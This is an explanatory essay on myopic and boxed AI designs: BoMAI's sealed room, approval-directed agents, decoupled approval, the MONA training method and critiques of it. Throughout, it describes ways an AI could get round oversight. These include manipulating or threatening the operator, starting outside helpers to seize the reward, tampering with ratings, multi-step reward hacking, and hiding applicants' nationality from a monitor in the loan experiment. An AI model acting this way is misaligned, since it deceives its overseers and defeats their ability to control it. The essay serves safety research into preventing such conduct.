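A helper is useful to a one-step agent only if it can affect the reward before the reward is final. Designers could try to prevent this by isolating the agent from the rest of the world until then. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI tries to maximize reward only within the current episode, so with one step per episode it would be a one-step agent.

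### A door that ends the episode

The computer that runs BoMAI sits in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI shows a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut.

The operator can press a button to leave at any time. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Episodes also have a time limit. Only an operator can start the next one, and doing so locks the door again.

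Cohen and colleagues argue that power over the outside world is useless to BoMAI. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all the episode's rewards, so nothing it causes outside could increase them.

Caring only about the next observation doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because a helper acting for it outside could delay that observation until the helper controlled the reward. BoMAI's words can leave the room only with the operator, who can't get out until the rewards are final. If the seal works, even a helper fast enough to beat a deadline couldn't act in time to change the rewards.

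The seal also depends on BoMAI caring only about the current episode. If it cared about later episodes, it could persuade the operator to start a helper after leaving the room, and the helper could take control of the room before the next episode began.

Cohen and colleagues sketch how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer sits in a wall where he can't reach it, and he types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's and think that a country or a large company could afford the room.

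The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the supports holding up the glass box. The proposed fix is noise cancellation, but the proposal leaves the engineering unsolved. The design also assumes a complete list of the ways information can travel through space. A very capable agent that wanted to get a message out would look for one missing from the list.

### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI doesn't start out knowing how its room works. It has to learn this by weighing many world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from its actions. AIXI averages over all its programs, but BoMAI picks the most probable model at the start of each episode and plans as if that model were true. At step j of episode i, it follows the policy π that maximises

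$$V=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\Big]$$

where ν̂ is the chosen model, m is the number of steps in an episode, and steps are numbered from 0. The sum contains no reward from any later episode.

An agent that always followed its current best model might never discover a better one, so BoMAI sometimes has to explore. A human mentor, who is not the operator, then chooses its actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is

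$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where IG is how much BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor's episode and η is a constant. In Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a commenter asked why the agent couldn't explore by itself. Cohen replied that an agent with insatiable curiosity would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't a strange cheat code.

Cohen and colleagues assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy. They then prove that if we square the exploration probabilities and add them up over all episodes, the expected total is finite. The mentor's help therefore becomes rare, although it may never stop. For example, an exploration probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem, and the mentor would then control about 14 of the first million episodes.

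Their main result on capability is that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\big(V^{\text{BoMAI}}_i-V^{\text{mentor}}_i\big)\ge 0$$

For any margin we pick, however small, BoMAI's expected reward eventually never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it holds for any task that the rewards describe. They expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor but don't prove it. Nobody could run BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

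### Rewards in a memory cell

The four-step argument shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI acts on its model's predictions, and the model could wrongly predict that outside power is useful.

For example, BoMAI might adopt the recording hypothesis, under which its reward is whatever a memory cell in the computer ends up containing. It could then expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting, after he leaves, a process that alters the cell. Ordinary experience fits this model as well as it fits the correct one, in which the reward is what the operator typed.

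In the forum discussion, a commenter suggested another mistake of this kind. BoMAI might write a message that leads people to run many copies of the same episode and give the copies high rewards, in the hope that its own episode is one of the copies. Cohen replied that the operator would have to leave the room first, so this had the same form as the memory-cell problem.

Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by giving models of this kind very little weight from the start. Each model is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, it can use only a tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes it can also use an unlimited tape, but it can't output any rewards then. Its starting weight is proportional to

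$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where β is a number between 0 and 1, so every extra cell multiplies the weight by β.

This favours models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. While the door is shut, nothing that happens outside affects the room, so a correct model can work out the outside events afterwards on the unlimited tape. The memory-cell model has to output the reward during the episode, so it must already have worked out what the operator will do after he leaves and how this will change the memory cell. If this takes 20 extra tape cells, the model starts with about a millionth of the correct model's weight when β is 1/2, and 10^-20 of it when β is 1/10.

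Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the chosen model is always benign}\big]=1$$

The theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption). This is plausible, because such a model has to represent part of the outside world as well as the room. But a model could leave out a few details of the room and use the saved memory for a crude picture of the outside. The assumption rules this out only for models accurate enough to need those details.

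The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of agents for simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network used by a better-than-average agent and compared its width with the number of numbers that describe the task's state. Tasks described by more numbers generally needed wider networks. A pendulum task described by 3 numbers needed a width of 8, while two walking-robot tasks, each described by 24 numbers, needed widths of 400 and 1,600.

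Network width is only a rough measure of memory, and the two walking robots differ by a factor of four although their states are the same size. A better test would compare a task with a larger version that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such data. They present their comparison as a sign that the assumption is testable, and say it doesn't settle whether the assumption is true.

### Before the guarantee starts

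The word "asymptotically" in the paper's title means the safety result holds only from some episode onwards, and we can't tell from the theorem which one. Before then, BoMAI could be using a model in which its reward depends on outside events, and could act on that model.

Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. That belief is enough for BoMAI to see no use in gaining power outside the room. To be dangerous, BoMAI would also need detailed knowledge of a world it never observes directly, which they expect it to acquire much later.

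In the forum discussion of an earlier draft, a critic argued that asymptotic safety is easier to prove than it sounds. If a model wrongly predicts that tampering with the memory will bring more reward, and BoMAI tries it and gets nothing, the model loses probability. BoMAI can therefore make this mistake only a finite number of times. But one attempt might be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen replied that his proof instead shows that the predictions about tampering become harmless without BoMAI ever having to test them. That makes the result more interesting, but it still doesn't cover the early episodes.

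Letting the mentor control the first few thousand episodes wouldn't completely close this gap. Cohen pointed out in the same discussion that BoMAI's predictions about its own choices become accurate only after it starts making them.

A harsher memory penalty could also make the early period longer. In an example with invented numbers, the true model needs 8 million cells and a cruder one needs 4 million. With β at 1/2, the crude model starts with 2^4,000,000 times as much weight as the true one. If the true model predicts each episode better by 100 bits, it catches up after 40,000 episodes. With a harsher penalty, β at 1/1,024, it catches up after 400,000. Until then, BoMAI might act on a model too inaccurate for the Space Requirements Assumption to apply to it.

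### The operator

The operator is the only thing in the room that BoMAI can easily influence. If he asks it to solve a problem, its reward depends on convincing him that its answer is correct, so it has an incentive to answer correctly only if he can recognise a correct answer. It could also manipulate him into typing a reward of 1 at every step.

Cohen accepts this. He thinks manipulating the operator would probably be harder than most tasks, and that people could change the setup and try again if it happened. For example, a second person could watch the operator and end the episode if he behaved strangely. Cohen and colleagues argue that deception is tolerable here because it isn't existentially dangerous, so people can learn from their mistakes.

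That reasoning assumes that a manipulated operator is harmless when he leaves the room. Cohen's first draft called the agent "benign", and a commenter, Wei Dai, objected to the word. The discussion that followed raised the possibility that BoMAI could persuade the operator of a worldview that implied he should be very generous to it. He might then want to spread that worldview, and if it were persuasive and wrong enough, it could permanently limit what humanity achieves, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

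Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no incentive to make the idea spread. Its incentive would be to have a devoted operator, and a devoted person usually can't take over the world. He compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which was reasonable to check but not to expect by default. He did adopt the word "unambitious" instead.

If this reply is right, a catastrophe is unlikely in any one episode, but the risk adds up over repeated fixes. The critic in this exchange pointed out that each time people block one kind of manipulation and try again, they might run into a worse kind. If each new version had an independent 1% chance of producing a catastrophic idea, the chance that at least one of 50 versions would produce one is about 39%.

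BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through him, so he could prevent the harm by doing nothing after he left. They add that human extinction probably wouldn't be its most believable threat. But the operator may not know which of his later actions would cause the harm. To be safe, he would have to ignore everything BoMAI had told him, which would make the episode useless.

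Another commenter claimed that the design is safe mainly because the operator is easy to manipulate. An agent that can get full reward that way has no reason to try anything harder. If developers chose an operator who was very hard to manipulate, escaping through the electronics might become the easiest way to get a high reward. Cohen disagreed, because escape brings no reward if the room is secure. But if the room has an undiscovered leak that lets BoMAI affect its reward from outside during the episode, an operator who is hard to manipulate gives BoMAI more reason to use the leak.

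### What people can still use it for

People can ask BoMAI only for work that someone can judge without leaving the room. A commenter gave the example of an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by saying no, because a yes would make him leave and BoMAI would get 0 for the rest of the episode. The same commenter later suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode whenever he liked. BoMAI would then have less reason to keep him there, as long as he remembered to enter the reward before leaving.

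Longer episodes and more people in the room would allow harder questions. Developers could also put automatic equipment inside. Cohen imagined a machine that makes a protein from BoMAI's instructions, measures what the protein does and sets the reward accordingly. He noted that the strength of the room would then matter even more.

For research that needs outside experiments, he suggested sending in a cancer scientist to ask for a proposal. She would test it outside and come back better able to judge the next one. BoMAI would be rewarded for how good a proposal looked to her at the time, not for whether it later worked, but its proposals might improve as her judgement did.

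Christiano objected that people who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter expected owners to remove the safety measures for the same reason. Cohen thought that owners wouldn't remove them if they believed that doing so would wipe out humanity, and that BoMAI didn't add to the pressure to try something dangerous. However, BoMAI doesn't reduce that pressure either.

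### The 2021 versions

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, change the memory penalty. A Turing machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and the earlier formula for the penalty counted only the tape. The new one measures a model's memory as

$$\ell+\log_2 S$$

where S is the number of internal states. Doubling the states costs as much as adding one cell. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the new starting weights have finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, which their theorems about learning require.

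The paper adds two versions of BoMAI that are supposed to give correct answers rather than merely convincing ones. In one, two agents in the sealed room argue for opposite answers to a yes/no question, and the operator picks the winner. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend against an equally capable opponent. Both agents lose if the door opens too early. Without the room, either would have a reason to seize power and settle the debate in its own favour.

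Critics had already discussed a similar idea in the comments on Cohen's forum post. One asked what the judge should do if an agent warned that its opponent was about to take over the judge's mind. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading the opponent's messages and give the agent that warned it a 25% chance of winning. The critic pointed out that an agent that was manipulating the judge would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent exposed it. Cohen's answer depended on the assumption that exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out, and neither of them knew how to test this without putting a person in the room.

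In the other version, the operator doesn't give a reward. At the end of each episode, he reads a description of a possible event and enters how likely he thinks it is. BoMAI tries to minimise his log loss. If it raises his estimate from 50% to 90% and the event occurs, the loss falls from 1 bit to about 0.15. BoMAI therefore has a reason to teach him things that improve his forecasts.

Like an ordinary forecaster, BoMAI might try to make events more predictable. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having it predict the record of outcomes as if its own actions had no influence on that record. BoMAI still needs the sealed room, because otherwise it could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

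Cohen had described an early form of this idea in the forum discussion, along with two of its weaknesses. With a simple scoring rule, the agent might tell the operator to bet against every proposed drug, since most drugs don't work. And if someone asked how to cure cancer, the agent might teach them economics instead, because their economic forecasts had the most room for improvement.

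## Rewarding actions by judgement instead of outcome

A sealed room stops an agent from reaching whatever sets its reward, but also from doing most useful work. In another family of designs, the agent is not confined, and an overseer rates its actions by judgement instead of measuring their outcomes. The simplest is Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, who takes whichever action he expects his overseer, Hugh, to rate most highly.

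The commenter who compared Arthur with one-step AIXI doubted that this would protect Hugh. If reading some argument would give Hugh alien values and make him rate Arthur highly, one-step AIXI would show it to him. The commenter thought Arthur would too, for essentially the same reason.

### Two ways to predict a rating

Christiano replied with a choice between NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which corrupts Hugh. Each action has two possible ratings, one from Hugh as he is now and one from a corrupted Hugh. Christiano gave no figures, so these are invented:

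| | Hugh's rating | Corrupted Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|
| NULL | 0.6 | 0 |
| HACK | 0.1 | 1 |

One-step AIXI predicts the rating Hugh would enter after each action. It predicts 0.6 after NULL, which leaves Hugh uncorrupted, and 1 after HACK, which corrupts him, so it chooses HACK.

Arthur makes a different comparison. Christiano's design requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur didn't take as well as the one he did, so we can picture a sheet with an entry for every action. Arthur predicts what the sheet says and picks the action with the highest expected entry. He may not know whether Hugh or the corrupted Hugh fills it in, but he assumes that the same person rates both actions. If P is his belief that a hack occurs, the expected ratings are

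$$\text{NULL: }\;0.6(1-P)+0\cdot P\qquad\qquad\text{HACK: }\;0.1(1-P)+1\cdot P$$

HACK has the higher expected rating only if P is above 1/3. (Christiano's comment, as posted, multiplies the honest ratings by P and the corrupted ones by 1 − P. He appears to have swapped them by mistake. With these numbers Arthur would then hack only if P were below 2/3, whereas Christiano concludes that he hacks only if P is high enough.)

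P is partly a belief about what Arthur himself will do, so it can be self-fulfilling. If he is sure he will choose NULL, P is close to zero and NULL looks better, but if he is sure he will hack, HACK looks better. Christiano thought that it was hard to know which would happen and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine his choice.

Outsiders can also raise P. If an intruder has a 40% chance of seizing Hugh's terminal and filling in the sheet as the corrupted Hugh would, Arthur prefers HACK even if he would never have started a hack without the intruder. Christiano considered outsiders the main remaining weakness.

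Arthur also gains nothing by making Hugh rate every action higher. Suppose action X would raise all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, and he would otherwise give X 0.5 and action Y 0.6. One-step AIXI expects a rating of 0.7 after X and 0.6 after Y, so it chooses X. Arthur chooses Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not his ratings have been raised.

All this depends on what Arthur has learned to predict. If Hugh had only ever rated the actions Arthur took, Arthur's history would fit AIXI's way of predicting ratings as well as it fits Arthur's own.

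### Rating an action as if it had not happened

Christiano put more trust in two other protections, which were a small action space and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give an action if Arthur had not taken it. Under that definition, HACK scores 0.1 and NULL scores 0.6, whatever Arthur believes about his own choice. The definition would also remove the reason to start a helper that seizes the terminal, because the only rating that counts is the one Hugh would have given if the helper had never started.

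We can't observe the rating an action would get in a world where it didn't happen, but training can approximate it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple method in which a supervisor rates each action before the agent carries it out, so the action can't corrupt its own rating.

In their own proposal, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently at each step from the same policy (its rule for choosing actions). It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training adjusts the policy according to that rating. If the action it carries out tampers with the ratings, the corrupted rating applies to the other action, which is no more likely than usual to be tampering.

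The table shows how much this helps (the calculation is a reconstruction). If the agent hacks in a fraction P of its steps and the rating arrives afterwards, a question about NULL earns 0.6(1 − P) on average, and a question about HACK earns 0.1(1 − P) + P. These are the same as Arthur's two formulas, so training discourages hacking in an agent that hacks less than a third of the time and encourages it in one that hacks more often. If corruption raised every rating by the same amount, training would always discourage hacking.

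None of these methods helps if the honest Hugh fails to recognise a hack. If HACK looks like good work to him and he would give it 0.7 himself, Arthur chooses it at any value of P.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea of approval into a training method that they tested on language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". MONA is a form of myopic training, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. It aims at the action

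$$a_i=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

where s is the current situation, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An AI research assistant that designs a good experiment gets credit for the design as soon as the overseer has read it. It gets no further credit for the design if the experiment succeeds.

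The formula looks much like the one for Self-AIXI, the agent that seemed short-sighted but scored each action with a learned estimate of everything that would follow. Self-AIXI learns that estimate from the rewards it later receives, so a successful trick raises the value of the actions that set it up. In MONA, the estimate comes from the overseer, so those actions earn more only if the overseer thinks they are a good idea.

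Farquhar and colleagues count a step as finished when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could use in its next choice. Writing a long report is one step if nobody replies until it is finished, while ten web requests are ten steps if the agent reads each result before sending the next request.

In single-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward for one undesired action, such as telling a user what the user wants to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the high total reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a burglar who switches off an alarm on Monday and robs the house on Tuesday needs both steps.

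MONA targets only multi-step hacks. It removes the reward for a takeover spread over forty actions if the overseer sees no merit in the early ones. MONA relies entirely on the overseer's judgement to guard against single-step hacks, such as an action that starts a helper and secures a reward before the next observation.

### What a MONA agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to make the claim about incentives precise. Arrows in the diagram run from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get more of what it maximises by controlling that variable directly. This incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something the agent maximises.

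In their diagram, a_i is the action at step i and s_i is the state it leads to. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, there is a path to the reward at every later step j:

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. A MONA agent maximises only r_i^I and r_i^A when it chooses a_i, which leaves two short paths:

$$a_i\to s_i\to r_i^I\qquad\qquad a_i\to s_i\to r_i^A$$

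It follows directly that the MONA agent has a control incentive over s_i and the two parts of its current reward, but not over any later state or reward (Theorem 3.1). Its action still affects the future, but it has no reason to prepare a hack that would increase its reward later.

The AI does have a reason to influence the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A helper that takes over the rating process before the rating is final would also influence the approval, and the theorem doesn't rule out this possibility.

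Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or entire research projects, which may take much longer than the action. If the agent acted first, a helper could use that time to interfere. Reaching the verdict before anyone carried out the action would prevent this.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three small tasks in which the agent could cheat over several steps. In each, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

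In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The code earned a reward for the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model already solved such problems too well to show much improvement, so they told it that it was a bad programmer.

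After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. Each method had ten training runs.

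In the second task, the same language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had biased the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the highest average reward possible without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

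The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, which meant that it was using nationality, although the monitor almost never penalised either model. The ordinary model had learned to hide the nationality in its summaries. To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

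In further tests, an untrained copy of the model could use the hidden information almost as well as the trained model early in ordinary training. Later the trained model did better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps. In another run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the monitor's penalty may have contributed little to the hiding.

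The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a puzzle on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both boxes.

For the approval, the researchers used the future reward that an expert program could expect after each action. The expert always pushed in just one box, so a blocked camera didn't raise the reward it could expect. An agent with a horizon of one step didn't learn to cheat, while agents with long enough horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did the task without cheating. Requiring more boxes to block the camera also made the safe horizon longer.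 Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

MONA could also undo a hack that an agent had already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, then used MONA to train it to push in one box instead. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the neural-network version of this puzzle. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took them from data that Google DeepMind released, so they confirm what the original runs found but are not an independent replication.

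### When approval depends on outcomes

Overseers might want to see the result of an action before they rate it, but this can bring multi-step hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and using the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The MONA model soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary in a way that influenced the frozen copy, so it was coordinating with that copy instead of with its own later step.

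Farquhar and colleagues think approval is safest when overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive kind of approval, because the overseer needs a complete plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. At the other extreme, the overseer waits until the task ends and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

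A more capable predictor isn't always safer. If a prediction market rated the loan summaries, some traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the model would score well. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack.

Heath replaced the perfect expert in the camera puzzle with a trained judge. He trained one simple classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that trained judges are safe. Heath's training runs also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most versions only once.

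Commenters in forum discussions of MONA have proposed ways to get better judges. In one proposal, copies of the agent debate whether each step is a good idea. In another, a weaker but more trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger one advises it. The adviser earns its reward if the weaker model judges the advice to be good, whether or not the advice works. If the reward depended on how well the weaker model then performed, the adviser could learn to manipulate that model, much as the loan summaries influenced the frozen copy.

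### How much the judge has to notice

MONA is supposed to work even if the overseer can't detect a hack. In a 2025 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan questioned MONA co-author David Lindner about this. Filan pointed out that ten copies of a trivial test can all be correct, and asked why a MONA model would write anything better if the first step rewards only correctness.

Lindner thought the main reason was that the model scoring the tests gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered this scoring realistic, since a human judge would also find ten identical tests strange.

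As an invented example, suppose that trivial tests earn 0.80 in the first step and thorough ones earn 0.82. In the second step, the code earns 1 after trivial tests and 0.6 after thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.80, against 1.42 for the thorough ones. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, so it favours the thorough tests. The overseer doesn't need to know that a hack is coming, but does need to rate the thorough tests higher. If the two ratings were reversed, MONA would favour the trivial tests too.

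Filan saw a similar gap in the loan experiment. MONA gives the model no reason to hide nationality in a summary, but it rewards the model in the second step for using any trace of nationality that ends up there by accident. Lindner suspected this might have happened with stronger training. He expected such accidents to be much rarer when a hack needs more than one bit of hidden information.

Random mistakes by the overseer may do little harm, as in the camera puzzle. Filan was more concerned about systematic mistakes. An overseer who consistently overrates one kind of preparation would train the agent to do it. Lindner thought that research on ordinary training from human feedback could help with this problem. Such training usually optimises one response at a time, so he considers it nearly a form of MONA already.

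### Steps too large to judge

Farquhar and colleagues accept that single-step hacking remains possible. For example, the model in the programming task could read its tests and write code that lists the expected answers. They argue that people can usually detect and prevent a hack more easily if it fits within one step. That becomes less plausible as steps get larger, and they say very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

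They advise keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. In the interview, Lindner suggested choosing the largest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. Following either rule would prevent a one-step takeover, but developers would need to know in advance how much one action could do. Farquhar and colleagues warn that strongly superhuman systems might need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short.

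Small steps and human judgement may also make the agent less capable. However, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert from any starting point if the approval for each action equals the reward that the expert could expect to earn by taking over after that action. The agent can do better than a perfect imitator of the expert because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step.

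An AI rewarded this way might still miss brilliant ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players but turned out to be excellent, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Filan disagreed about this example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He suggested using a strong amateur's evaluations as the approval for a new Go program, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur.

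Farquhar and colleagues preferred to monitor the systems of 2025 for reward hacking and fix it when it appeared. They recommended MONA only for more capable systems whose hacks people might not be able to detect or fix.

### Long hacks by accident

Short-sighted training can also produce a multi-step hack if each step happens to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that even a perfectly trained MONA agent will avoid such hacks. They could not even prove that a shorter horizon always makes an agent worse at collecting long-term reward.

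Their counterexample is a choice between two paths:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one step takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. With a horizon of two, it takes the lower path, because 9 is more than −9. With a horizon of three, it takes the upper path again. If the reward of 100 came from a hack, the one-step agent would reach it and the two-step agent would not.

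Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They argue that strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find in the real world, and that an agent is very unlikely to find one without planning for it. That seems reasonable for a hack with many precise steps, but it is less reassuring for plans in which every step earns reward, like the growth of the trading system that was rewarded for each increase in its money.

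### Approving a helper

An overseer can also approve a dangerous plan because its results look good. Filan imagined an AI that proposes a new corporate structure. The overseer rewards the proposal because they correctly predict large profits but don't foresee that the company will make them dishonestly. They would have had no reason to approve it if they had foreseen neither the profits nor the dishonesty, and would have refused if they had foreseen both. Lindner agreed that the danger lies in this partial understanding, but found it hard to think of realistic cases.

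Filan then gave a case that resembles the helper in the one-step takeover. The AI proposes to start an optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and give it a goal. The overseer can check that the goal sounds right and that the optimiser will probably achieve it, but can't predict how. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves the proposal on those grounds has in effect rewarded the outcome in advance. He said a good approval process has to avoid this, but he had no general way to do so.

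The AI in this case doesn't need to tamper with its rating. Even if the overseer gives the proposal a final rating before anyone carries it out, a one-step agent will propose whichever helper the overseer likes best, indifferent to what the helper does afterwards. Filan considered a rule against approving new optimisers but doubted that overseers could always recognise one, since even talking to a friend is a little like starting an optimiser.

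## Whether trained systems would be one-step agents

An overseer who rates each proposal by itself doesn't learn what the AI is trying to achieve. Developers can choose a reward, but they can't write aims directly into a neural network. Training adjusts the network until its outputs earn a high reward, and the network could end up with any aim that leads to those outputs. In tests, MONA kept small systems from learning to cheat over several steps, but a system could behave well in those tests without caring only about its next reward.

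### Two agents that act alike

*Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that lists ways AI systems might come to care about the distant future, describes a company that trains an AI to add features to its software product. A manager rates each feature immediately by guessing how many users it will attract. The AI can earn high ratings by simulating the release of each possible feature and picking the one that attracts the most users. It would then be choosing features for their effect on the company's growth, even though nothing after the manager's rating counted in its training.

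The post takes this point from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubts that myopic training has clear safety benefits. Ngo shows that the ambiguity is general. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. A one-step agent picks the action with the highest M. Now define a reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where s' is the situation that follows. A far-sighted agent that maximises this reward with discount factor γ always chooses the same actions as the one-step agent.

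Suppose the manager rates testing a feature before release at 0.9 and skipping the tests at 0.5, and rates the best action afterwards at 0.8 either way. With γ = 0.9, R is 0.18 for testing and −0.22 for skipping. The far-sighted agent also counts the future, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in both cases. Its totals are 0.9 and 0.5, the manager's original ratings, so it runs the tests too.

Developers therefore can't tell which of the two agents they have, even from perfect performance. The agents may behave differently once they can influence the ratings. Ngo accepts that if tampering raises the ratings at certain steps, a far-sighted agent has a reason to steer towards those steps, whereas an agent trained myopically learns only to tamper when it happens to get the chance.

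One commenter objected that, by this formula, even an agent that scored its actions at random would count as a far-sighted maximiser of some reward, though nobody expects such an agent to seek power. The objection seems right. The formula means that good behaviour during training is poor evidence against long-term aims, but it gives no reason to think that a trained system has them.

### Who predicts the consequences

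Ngo also thinks that myopic training requires too much of the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent according to how well the email worked. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately, which requires predicting its effects accurately. Ngo thinks that the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the agent to do this.

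The prediction could even give the agent a way to manipulate the overseer. In Ngo's example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, so that no single output is long enough to manipulate anyone. It plans a bestseller full of pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book and reads the propaganda in that prediction, which sways it to give a slightly higher rating. Training then reinforces the plan. A vaguer prediction might leave out the propaganda, but Ngo expects it would also leave out details the overseer needs for difficult work, such as which nuts and bolts a rocket will require months later.

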